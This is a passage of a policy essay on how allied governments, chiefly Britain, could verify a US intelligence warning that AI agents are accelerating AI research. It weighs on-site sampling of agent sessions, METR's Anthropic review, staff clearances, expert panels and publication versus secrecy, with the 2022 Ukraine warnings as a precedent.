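An ally has to look at a company's work to learn whether the company really uses its agents for research. Inspectors cannot read millions of agent sessions, but they could ask for a complete list of the sessions in a given month, choose some at random on the day of the visit, and read those on site. For each session, they would note what the researcher asked for, whether the agent succeeded, whether a person stepped in, and whether anybody used the result. They would leave with only the totals.

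Inspectors could estimate the success rate to within about five percentage points by reading a random sample of 400 sessions. A much smaller sample can reveal careless record-keeping. If the company had misclassified 5% of its sessions, inspectors who read 60 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

A company could leave sessions off the list that inspectors sample from, so inspectors should compare the list with something that would be hard to falsify along with it, such as the processor time the agents used. They should sample people as well as sessions, because use is very uneven and a sample of sessions alone would mostly describe what the heaviest users do. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers ran up as much as $23,000 of agent use in a day, almost ten times the median.

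This method exposes far more than a test does. Agent sessions contain the company's current ideas, including failed ones, which could save a competitor months. Hurel and colleagues do not rate such records, but they rate training data and methods as high-risk for "capability reconstruction", in which someone learns enough about how a company works to build a similar model. A company would probably insist that inspectors take no notes on methods and agree not to work for a competitor for some time.

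METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest precedent for such a check. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked there for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the analysis. Studying this one company took roughly half a person-year of work, and the staff still did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

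The visit did allow outsiders to disagree with the company. METR's staff read the private version of Anthropic's risk report. In their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Nobody could have reached that judgement with much confidence from the public version.

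One term METR negotiated with Anthropic would suit an ally well. Anthropic could remove confidential material from the published assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose any removals and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. British inspectors could ask for the same right when reporting to their own ministers. Ministers who weren't allowed to see the evidence could at least learn that the inspectors had seen it and how much of the conclusion depended on it.

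### Why task success does not settle speed

An ally that had confirmed both capability and use would still not know how much faster the research was going. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1−f) + f/s)

If agents do half the work of a 100-day project ten times as fast, that half takes 5 days instead of 50. The other half still takes 50 days, so the whole project takes 55 days and is only about 1.8 times as fast.

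The share has to be measured in working time, not tasks. An agent might complete half the tasks that researchers give it, but if those tasks used to fill only 10% of a project's time, doing them ten times as fast would make the project only about 1.1 times as fast. Agents can also slow the work down. If agents took on half of a 100-day project, and people spent so long correcting their work that this half took 60 days instead of 50, the project would take 110 days. A count of completed tasks would not reveal the delay.

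The formula can also understate the effect of AI, because agents may do work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It measures the speed of research work, whereas the warning is about how fast the models improve. OpenAI cautions that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its figures on agent use and task success.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop in AI research into three steps. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. A shortage of computing power could weaken the second step, because extra researchers, human or artificial, achieve little without processors to run their experiments. Davidson thinks METR's finding of a roughly twofold speedup rules out the strongest versions of this objection,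 but that a shortage could still matter later. Some of the recent speedup may also have come from the third step, if reinforcement learning made progress easier.

To estimate speed, inspectors would therefore have to look at results over time as well as the agents' work. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied the method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end is more worrying for an ally, because a factor of 1.1 would mean that progress had barely sped up.

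They then had to decide how much of the change AI had caused. They were confident that growth in training compute did not explain it, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80%. Given the estimate of 1.9, research without AI's contribution would have been about 1.18 times as fast as before (1 + 0.2 × 0.9). But British inspectors with the same access could reasonably guess 50%.

### Working in a joint team

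A joint team, like the nuclear working groups under the 1958 agreement, would let Britain see how the Americans made such judgements. A few British specialists would work on the same data as their American colleagues from the start.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the force of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, which let them compare their methods on the same events. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control agreements, and conclude that research on verifying claims about AI may suit cooperation even between rivals. CAISI and AISI could make a similar comparison by each using its own method to measure research speed at the same willing company over the same month.

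Only a few people would see the secrets, which limits the exposure, but they would see nearly all of them. The American side would have to clear them to learn about its sources, and the company would have to accept them. They might also be unable to tell their own government what had convinced them.

The main danger is that a team that works together for months may come to share mistakes. British members could guard against this by writing down their own estimate before hearing the American one. The team should also report disagreement, because an ally would learn more from the spread of opinions than from a single agreed number. Brinsa notes that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the Anthropic assessment judged the company to be improving its models about twice as fast, so presumably some did not.

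### Comparing the evidence with the ally's own information

Britain could also check an American report against what it already knows, without needing permission. AISI could use its own past tests to see whether a laboratory's releases began improving faster around the time the report describes. If the laboratory is foreign, British intelligence might have its own source. This is the only method that exposes nothing belonging to the originating state, and the only one that uses evidence the originating state had no chance to select.

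Checking the evidence against public scores is slow, because companies use models internally for months before they release them. It can also give a different answer for reasons that are hard to identify. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, its estimate of Anthropic's speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A British analyst who had only public scores might get a figure nearer 1.4 and suspect the Americans of exaggerating, when the difference came from the choice of data.

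AISI could get better evidence about speed by running an experiment in which British AI researchers list their upcoming tasks and AISI randomly chooses which ones the researchers may use agents for. If the tasks with agents took half as long on average as those without, Britain would have direct evidence, independent of any company's records, that agents speed up at least some AI research. The researchers would be using released models and less computing power than a frontier laboratory has, so the result would not reveal how fast research was moving at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it would show whether a claimed doubling was believable.

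### Why a proof is easier to check

None of this would be necessary if the secret were a mathematical result. A proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so a few specialists can check it line by line without knowing who wrote it, what the author hoped to gain, or the circumstances in which it was written. Many cryptographic claims are as easy to test, even if the method stays secret. For example, GCHQ could have set the Americans a challenge over the finding of December 2026.

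An ally could check some of the evidence about AI research by setting tasks itself. Britain's AISI, for example, could send a company 150 new research tasks, each about three hours' work for a specialist, and ask for the finished work within three hours. A few British experts could then run the code and see whether it did what the tasks required, without access to the model. To fake the result, the company would need about 150 researchers working at the same time, which would be hard to keep secret.

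But the returned work would support only the claim about capability. AISI could not tell from any set of answers whether the company's research had sped up.

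## Are there enough cleared people able to judge the evidence?

To make most of these checks, Britain would need people with both the security clearance to see the evidence and the technical knowledge to judge it. A dozen could probably handle a warning about one laboratory, since METR studied Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. But they would need their clearances before the warning came, and few people have the right mix of skills.

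### What a cleared expert would need to know

An expert has to know how a laboratory organises its training runs. Researchers usually try ideas in many small experiments, see which ones still work in bigger models, and combine the best in one large, expensive run. They can also take an old base model, train it further with reinforcement learning and release the result under a new name. Suppose an agency learns that a foreign laboratory now finishes a model every three months instead of every six. AI agents may have halved the research time, but the laboratory may also have bought more chips, trained smaller models, or stopped pretraining each model from scratch. An expert would ask which models share a base, while somebody who had never worked on a training run might take the shorter gap as proof of automation.

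The expert also has to know how a test can overstate a model's ability even when nobody cheats. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing each task on each attempt. If testers allow 10 independent attempts and count a task as solved when any of them succeeds, the model solves about 89% of the tasks (1 − 0.8¹⁰). That figure is accurate, but the work is hardly automated if a researcher has to find the two or so successful attempts in every ten.

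Measures of research speed can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month that take 12 days each, and its agents then add 150 quick checks that take a day each. The median experiment now takes one day instead of 12, though none of the original experiments runs faster. An expert would ask how long comparable experiments took before and after the change.

Intelligence analysts are trained to ask where a report came from, whether two reports share a source, whether somebody wanted the agency to find a document, and what another service means by "moderate confidence". Few AI researchers have this training. Curveball's false story was technically plausible, and a researcher who judged a stolen document only by whether its experiments made sense could easily accept a forgery.

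### Why few people have both sets of skills

Analysts cannot learn how frontier research works from textbooks, because a handful of companies do most of it and keep their methods secret. Researchers who leave those companies for an intelligence agency know the methods, but their knowledge soon goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI at the start of 2026 would have seen about half an agent-workday for each human workday, but by November the ratio was nearly six to one.

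Pay is another obstacle. The American think tank IFP budgets a salary of $195,200 for a technical specialist at CAISI. That was the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, and IFP argues that senior researchers would need more. Frontier companies can pay senior researchers several times as much, partly in shares. AISI also pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical talent into government. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff that includes former OpenAI and Google employees. Some good people will evidently take a pay cut for this work. For a high clearance, they also have to let investigators examine their private lives, and they may need permission to publish.

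Nationality rules exclude many others. Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, reserves American clearances for citizens. Agencies may give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for a particular project, but only to information that the United States could release to that person's country. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship, and some of those researchers have since become Americans, but the rule must still exclude a large part of the field.

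Britain allows non-citizens to be vetted, but it normally expects applicants for Developed Vetting, its highest common clearance, to have lived in the country for about 10 years. GCHQ hires only British citizens. A researcher who moved from California to join AISI three years ago could therefore have trouble getting permission to read the evidence, even if they were one of AISI's best judges of it.

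### Staff and budgets

Britain is the best placed of the four receiving allies in the Five Eyes. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff on its home page, but does not break the number down by clearance. Some of its leaders have worked in both AI and national security. Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, and the institute also lists policy and operations staff from the national security community. Britain therefore probably has enough people with the technical skills, but it is harder for an outsider to judge whether enough of them are already cleared to read a Top Secret report.

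The American institute, CAISI, is much smaller than AISI. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), which would put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. IFP puts the American institute's fiscal 2026 funding at $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power.

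The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million during a committee session on a bill covering CAISI, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

CAISI has also lost leaders. ABC News reports that the administration hired and fired a director within days in April, that the next one resigned after a few months, and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The same month, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating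 AI policy. Moving the officials might help an ally, because the Director also settles disputes between agencies over what to release and would now have more reason to consult people who understand AI. But it would leave fewer experienced people at CAISI, which does the testing.

The shortage of American experts affects an ally before it receives any evidence. IFP reports that briefings to American policymakers are infrequent because too few experts are available to give them, and that the briefings tend to be "high-level and sanitized". It estimates that CAISI, on a budget of about $26 million, would have little capacity to advise intelligence agencies on what to collect about foreign AI projects. Without that advice, an agency could intercept a laboratory's messages for months and discard the ones about experiment times.

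The other three allies have fewer resources. Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Australia announced one at the end of 2025 with A$29.9 million. New Zealand had not announced a comparable body by then. An institute the size of Canada's or Australia's could have three or four cleared staff, but it would struggle if two of them left.

### How long a clearance takes

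Employees of American contractors who apply for a first Top Secret clearance wait an average of 243 days, or about eight months, according to 2026 figures reported by the recruitment site ClearanceJobs. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97, and the final decision 126. If an expert applied on the day of a warning, the laboratory could have changed a great deal by the time they were cleared to read the evidence.

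The government's own figures look better but are less complete. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* puts the investigation for Top Secret and similar cases at 60 days, down from 157, but this covers only one stage of vetting and only the fastest 90% of cases. Pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. The council estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can start work after a preliminary check, but starting a job does not in itself entitle anyone to read Top Secret reports. All these numbers deserve some caution because GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate.

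Even agencies with urgent work have to wait for new staff to be cleared. In September, the head of CISA, the American agency that signed the Five Eyes cyber warning, said roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Britain publishes a target for vetting times but few results. ONR's *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024), a reply from the British nuclear regulator, gives the target as completing 85% of cases within 95 days. The regulator then aims to make its own decision within another 95 days, so an applicant could wait more than six months even if both stages finish on time. According to NAO's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), by Britain's public spending watchdog, only 7% of cases met the 95-day limit in April 2022.

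An MP asked in November 2025 what proportion now met it. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025), in *Government Departments*, said only that the vetting agency was meeting its targets. Jarvis (2026), in *Defence*, gave a similar answer in April 2026 and added that more detail could prejudice national security. The service has probably recovered, but outsiders cannot check how far.

Australia is more open about how long vetting takes. Its vetting agency, AGSVA (2026), reports that clearances at the highest level it handles took a median of 184 working days, or about eight and a half months, over the year to 26 November. The median for the 2025–26 financial year was 116 working days. Priority cases took 84 working days.

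These priority queues matter because a government needs few AI experts. NAO reported that British departments could ask for faster vetting in up to 3% of their cases, and moving a dozen people to the front would hardly delay anyone else. AI may also shorten the wait. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an American official who wants AI to make very small decisions and pass the results to a person. In the 2026 figures, though, the final decision took longer than the investigation, so faster checks would remove only part of the delay.

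### Rooms and computers

A clearance is of little use without a secure place to read the evidence. In the United States, people normally read the most sensitive intelligence in rooms built to prevent eavesdropping, on networks cut off from the internet. Britain has similar arrangements. If an institute's specialists have to book a room across London each time they want to check the evidence, they will check it less often.

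The arrangements suit a two-page assessment better than a large set of data. Suppose the United States gave Britain records of 400 agent sessions, each 50 pages long. At two minutes a page, one person would need about 667 hours to read them, or almost 17 working weeks. Testers can ask an AI model to search such records for suspicious passages, but on a classified network they can use only models that security officials have approved and somebody has installed. If the records and the only approved model both came from Company X, the testers would be relying on the company's product to find faults in its own records.

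An ally can rerun a calculation on experiment times on an ordinary computer, but rerunning 150 research tasks requires specialised processors, the testing software and the model itself, all on the classified network. The ally could set up the processors and software in advance and practise on models it already has. This would be a considerable burden, because AISI couldn't use processors in a sealed room for its other tests, and somebody would have to keep the software there up to date by hand.

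### Clearing outside experts in advance

A government could clear a reserve of university researchers and independent testers before it has any evidence to show them. They would stay in their jobs, keep up with the field, and come in for a few days when a warning arrived. Britain could begin with specialists who already advise AISI.

The main burden falls on the experts, who would have to accept intrusive checks and limits on what they could publish, though they might never be called on. An expert who learned from a secret report that a laboratory had doubled its research speed might have to avoid the subject in public, even when newspapers were discussing it. Some of the best independent critics would refuse clearance for that reason, and public debate would suffer if they accepted it.

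A reserve of cleared experts is also awkward to justify under American rules, which limit clearances to the number of people an agency's work requires. An agency would have to argue that being ready for a warning is necessary work. Regular exercises would make that argument easier and show which experts could still judge a current training run.

### Lending staff between allies

The nuclear laboratories' exchanges under the 1958 agreement are a precedent for seconding staff between AISI and CAISI. A British tester who spent a year in Washington would learn what the Americans count as a completed research task and whom to call about an unexpected result. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists guest researcher arrangements among the ways outside experts can join CAISI's work, so an exchange might need no new institution. CAISI also works with the intelligence agencies on testing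 methods, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so a British guest could meet the people who would write an American assessment.

The tester would still be a foreigner under American classification rules, so colleagues would have to discuss NOFORN material without them, and might well exclude them from the most interesting parts of the work. The lending institute would also lose somebody it needs. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. AISI could probably spare two people out of more than 100, but CAISI would find it harder to send two back because it has a smaller budget and has recently lost staff.

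### Standing panels

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, has advised the American government on technical questions since 1960. Members do much of the work in the summer. They choose new members themselves, which gives them some independence from the officials who ask the questions. A similar panel on AI could have about 15 members from the five countries and meet every quarter. If its members looked at real company data even when nothing seemed wrong, they would know what ordinary progress looked like before being asked about a sudden change. If each member worked 20 days a year, the total would be 300 working days, a little more than one full-time job.

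Advisers who are independent of government may still have outdated knowledge. In January 2017 JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, published a study for the Defense Department that played down artificial general intelligence as a small part of AI. Many computer scientists would have agreed at the time. A panel on AI research automation would need members who had trained large models in the past year or two, and would have to replace them often. The panel would also depend on its sponsor to keep operating. The Pentagon ended its contract with JASON in 2019, and the group survived because the agency responsible for nuclear weapons took it on.

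A recent panel on cryptography, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, worked without clearances. As of 29 November, it had 21 members from universities, research institutes and industry in the United States, Europe and Asia (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). They serve in a personal capacity, and the group's website mentions no formal authority. A security engineer at Anthropic announced the group but stressed that it was independent of the company.

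The next day, Anthropic published its research on lattice cryptography, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group published an assessment of it. Anthropic had given several of the group's members the results on 16 November, two weeks before publication. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) distinguished the mathematical importance of the findings from the danger they posed. The new quantum attack showed that making the standards larger in a certain way would add much less security than experts had believed. But against the current standards, it would be far slower than attacks already known. Even against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The group expected the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption.

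This is what a minister would want from a specialist panel, and it took only two weeks. But the group was judging mathematics that Anthropic was about to publish. To judge a claim about research speed, it would have needed private records, which the company would have been much less likely to show to 21 people around the world. The group could also judge only what Anthropic chose to send. It asked AI laboratories to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. A panel on AI research automation should ask for the same things, because a list of the experiments that agents failed to complete would help it assess their successes.

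Sharing a finding with more people also makes it more likely to leak. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wrote on 3 December that rumours about encryption had emerged over the previous ten days, which means they started roughly a week after Anthropic sent out its results. This does not show that a reviewer talked, since Anthropic's own staff also knew, but an intelligence agency would notice the timing.

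### Company employees

The people who produced a laboratory's records are best able to explain them. An engineer at Company X could tell in minutes whether experiments sped up because of AI agents or because the company bought more processors. A government could clear such people in advance, and companies that do classified work already employ some who have clearances.

Company X's own staff have the same reasons as the company to overstate or understate its progress, and may own its shares, so they should not decide whether it is close to automating its research. A rival company's staff would have less reason to overstate Company X's progress, but they would learn its methods, and Company X would almost certainly refuse to let them in.

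Former employees are a better choice for a panel than current ones, provided they have sold their shares and agree not to return to the industry for about a year. These conditions would be expensive for them, and their knowledge becomes less useful with each month away. Current employees are better as witnesses. A panel could question several of them separately about the same experiment and compare their answers with the logs. British experts would benefit from attending with American officials, because a witness who knowingly makes a false statement to the US government about a matter within its authority commits a crime.

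## Would publishing the evidence work better than a secret briefing?

If a government publishes its evidence, its allies don't need cleared experts to judge it. Britain tried this on 30 November 2026, when AISI released its primer on AI research automation. AISI's directors had written to Andy Burnham the day before about the growing risks from AI, and Burnham asked them to publish the letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

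### The case for publishing

Publication is fast and makes the evidence available to everyone. The letter went online at 15:24 London time, and about three hours later Singapore's Straits Times reported AISI's findings in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Singapore is outside the Five Eyes, and no disclosure officer had to decide whether to share the findings with it. By contrast, a routine American request to share one classified report with one ally can take seven working days.

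Publishing the evidence also opens it to critics whom nobody would have thought to give a security clearance. Soon after OpenAI published its loss curve in November, outsiders were debating what had caused the bend in it. An ally's minister could ask any university expert about the bend. If the curve were an American secret, originator control would forbid that. The UK government gave a similar reason for publishing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, saying it wanted government, industry and researchers to have a shared evidence base.

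Readers can usually trace a published figure to its source, so they are less likely to count one set of company logs as several sources. Publication also makes it harder for a company to give its public and confidential readers different impressions.

Release markings don't restrict information that the government has officially published, and export controls generally don't either. But the government first has to declassify its own material, and a company has to agree to give up its secret. Publication therefore replaces many small decisions about who may see the evidence with one large, irreversible decision.

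The British example also shows how much a government can leave out. On the Saturday before he published the letter, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and pressed them on what they were seeing in their own research. His office announced the calls but not what the companies told him, so foreign governments could read only what AISI had told the Prime Minister. They could not rerun AISI's tests from a four-page letter either. Burnham also wanted the G20 countries to agree on principles for AI safety in 2027. An ally that disliked this policy might read the letter more sceptically, though Burnham's aim is no reason to think the letter is wrong.

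### The case for secrecy

Intelligence agencies object that publishing evidence will let the target work out how they obtained it. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) calls the resulting loss of intelligence an "adaptation cost" and gives a British example. In 1927 the Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify a police raid on the Soviet trade mission. The Soviet government changed its codes, and for the next two decades British codebreakers could read far fewer of its most secret diplomatic messages.

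A foreign AI laboratory could react in the same way. If the United States revealed that AI agents ran most of a Chinese laboratory's experiments, the laboratory would start looking for the intercepted message or disloyal employee that gave this away. It could also try to deceive the analysts. If it learned that they judged its speed by the time between its model releases, it could hold back a finished model for three months to appear slower.

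Companies worry instead that publication would expose their methods to every competitor, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's assessment. A confidential briefing would expose those methods only to a few officials who have promised to keep them secret.

Some findings are also dangerous in themselves. Publishing a description of the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, for example, could help somebody use them before organisations had replaced the affected systems. Evidence of AI research automation varies in how dangerous it is to publish. A list of the research tasks that agents do best could help a rival, but saying only that a laboratory's research has doubled in speed would reveal much less.

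American secrecy about AI already goes further than these reasons require. The Next Web reported that the government has classified both the threshold for coverage and the tests of hacking ability in the voluntary review of frontier models that began with the executive order of June 2026. A developer who knew the threshold could build a model just below it, which is a sensible argument for keeping it secret. But the White House also withheld the framework that explains how the review works, which was not classified. An official said that materials being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

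Officials briefed a handful of companies on the framework in August. According to people briefed on it, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework excluded open models and covered closed ones with "state-of-the-art" capabilities, a term it did not clearly define. Semafor reported industry fears that companies left out of the meeting would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Critics quoted by Nolan (2026) thought the secrecy might give the briefed companies a head start.

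*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it. The two sides reached an agreement over the documents in September, but the White House's cyber office still refused to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of 30 October, the government listed 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one of the records was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for withholding it, including Exemption 1, which covers classified information. Either some of the seven pages were classified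 all along, or officials classified them after August.

In June, officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it reviewed, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Gizmodo. Those reports had let allies compare American test results with their own without asking anyone. The administration is withholding its rules for testing models, so it is unlikely to volunteer what the tests show about AI research.

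### The warnings before Russia invaded Ukraine

In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States and Britain gave allies unusually detailed intelligence in private and published a good deal of it.

Satellite images showed Russian troops gathering near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, but analysts didn't know why. A Western intelligence official recalled in the BBC's *Ukraine*, an account based on interviews with people involved, that from the summer American and British agencies saw a small group of senior people planning to invade the whole country. President Biden saw the assessments in October and reportedly said, "Okay, we can dumb this down and make it unclassified" (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024, *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*).

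#### How the two governments released the intelligence

American officials first shared their intelligence in private. In early November the director of the CIA, William Burns, flew to Moscow to tell the Russians that the United States knew what they were planning. Two weeks later Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, briefed the NATO allies in Brussels. Officials showed European governments maps of where Russia would place its artillery and its ground, air and naval forces, and described the cyber attacks and disinformation that would come first (Stars and Stripes, 2022). In 2014, by contrast, American agencies had refused to let the White House tell even NATO what they knew about Russian forces in Crimea and eastern Ukraine.

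Releasing material to the public took more work. In Washington, declassification specialists worked around the clock to decide what they could release without exposing a source. They could support part of the case with satellite images that anyone could buy. In London, the Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees the government's main intelligence judgements, first concluded that an invasion was "highly likely". Officials then vetted individual items from British and American agencies. The procedure was strict because of the Iraq failure, but it could be quick. One official remembered highly classified material appearing on his desk one day and in public the next.

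In January and February the releases became frequent and specific. Britain named people whom Russia planned to install as a puppet government in Kyiv. The United States described a Russian plan to stage an attack using corpses and blame it on Ukraine.

Dylan and Maguire separate raw intelligence, such as an intercepted call, from finished assessments and from public statements based on those assessments. Apart from satellite images and some confidential briefings to journalists, nearly everything the two governments released before the invasion was a statement. The weakness of relying on statements showed when Ned Price, the State Department's spokesman, described a faked video that Russia was supposedly considering as a pretext. Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked where the declassified information was. When Price replied that he had just delivered it, Lee objected that he had made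 "a series of allegations."

#### Which governments doubted it, and why

France had its own view of the Russian build-up and understood it well, but disagreed with its allies about what Russia would do next. The chief of the French defence staff, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that his services thought conquering Ukraine "would have a monstrous cost and that the Russians had other options". They were right about the cost. By August 2023 American officials privately put Russian casualties at 300,000, including 120,000 dead. But the French services wrongly assumed that Vladimir Putin would weigh that cost as they did. They changed their minds only on the evening before the attack, because of intelligence from allies, and the head of military intelligence later lost his job.

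French officials also suspected British and American motives, because both countries were openly trying to influence French policy and because the French remembered Iraq. The Americans and British would not share their sources, so the French could not settle their doubts by examining them. An official told the BBC that withholding sources sometimes made allies' disbelief hard to overcome.

Germany doubted the warnings too. Its foreign intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, reportedly told Burns shortly before the invasion that it would not happen, and was in Ukraine for talks when it began. Kahl later said that the British and Americans had been "a little more courageous" in their assessments and had got earlier dates wrong. Officials had indeed thought an attack likely on 20 January, and Biden had told allies that it could come on 16 February.

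Even Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was unconvinced. An adviser close to him thought until the last moment that Putin was bluffing. Zelensky also had a reason to play down the warnings in public, because he believed they were causing panic and damaging the economy. Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the east, so Russian forces outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by 12 to 1 in the opening stages.

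#### What the disclosures achieved

Publicly releasing intelligence did not stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Gustafson and colleagues argue that it could never have deterred Putin. The releases may have disrupted Russia's attempts to invent a pretext, though this assumes Russia needed one (NDU Press, 2023).

Officials from both countries say the disclosures made the Western response faster and more united. *Open Secrets*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, also credits the disclosures with helping the United States rally its allies. This is plausible, but the officials were judging their own work, and the invasion would have united many governments even if they had not been warned.

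Germany's behaviour suggests that publishing intelligence changed what its chancellor said sooner than what he was prepared to do. In December the new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, still seemed to want a fresh start with Moscow. By mid-February, with disclosures appearing almost daily, he was threatening "serious consequences", but he still refused to send weapons to Ukraine or to threaten publicly to cancel a new Russian gas pipeline. He changed those policies only after Russia recognised two breakaway provinces and invaded. Dylan and Maguire think public intelligence encouraged legislators and journalists to press hesitant governments, which found it harder to keep to their old positions.

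The warnings of Russia's invasion were most useful to governments that already believed them. Those governments had time to plan sanctions, and Britain sent Ukraine anti-tank weapons before the invasion. But the agencies that gave the warnings, despite knowing Russia's plan in detail, wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

#### How a warning about AI would differ

Allies could agree that AI agents complete half of a laboratory's research tasks and still disagree about whether progress will speed up, just as France accepted the troop numbers but rejected the forecast. Publishing more figures would not necessarily settle that disagreement.

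The warning would also be hard to prove right, because a doubling in the speed of research is not as visible as an invasion. American and British agencies recovered some of the reputation they had lost over Iraq because Russia invaded Ukraine within days of their forecasts. A warning might even prevent what it predicted. In 1961 Britain sent troops to Kuwait to stop an Iraqi attack that never came, which left it unclear whether the troops had deterred Iraq or the intelligence had been wrong. If a laboratory slowed down after governments published a warning about it, sceptics could conclude that there had been nothing to worry about.

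Outsiders would also have less evidence to check the claims against. Anyone could compare the American account of Russia's troops with commercial satellite images. The closest equivalents for AI are released models and the companies' own published figures, neither of which shows what a laboratory is doing now.

### A public summary, a fuller version and the raw data

A government could publish part of its evidence, give allied governments more, and let a few cleared experts see the rest. The table applies this approach to the hypothetical assessment of Company X.

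| Version | What it would contain | Whom it could persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Research has doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI. Computing power also rose. The judgement rests mainly on one company's records. | Legislators, journalists and outside researchers, that the subject needs attention |
| Version for allied governments | Experiment times, task success, the 40% rise in computing power, and how analysts separated its effect from that of the agents | Intelligence analysts and ministers, that the reasoning holds if the data is sound |
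| Raw data for cleared experts | A random sample of agent sessions, the company's logs, and access to the model | Technical specialists, that the data is sound |

If the public summary only repeated evidence the British official had already seen, it would not change the official's 56% estimate that the claim is true. It could still help politically, because a minister who wants to prepare for faster AI progress needs money and parliamentary time, and both will be easier to get if Parliament has read the warning.

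The version for governments would be the most useful one for analysts, who could use it to challenge the American assumption about how computing power affects research speed. But unless someone they trusted had checked the logs, they would have to accept the 40% figure without verification.

The cleared experts therefore need to be able to tell everyone else what they found. They could insist, as METR did at Anthropic, on the right to disclose any removals. A sentence such as "British experts examined the company's records and consider this summary fair" would reveal no methods, and would help a reader in Canberra or The Hague more than another page of selected figures.

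All three versions would have to express the same degree of confidence. If the public summary described a speedup as "significant" and the confidential version put it at a factor of two, a leak would make the government look as though it had been hiding something, and allies would trust the next summary less. Gustafson and colleagues note that after Russia invaded Ukraine, American officials sometimes released intelligence in which they had only low or medium confidence, to get ahead of Russia. The paper warns that a few false alarms of this kind could use up the trust that the accurate warnings had earned.

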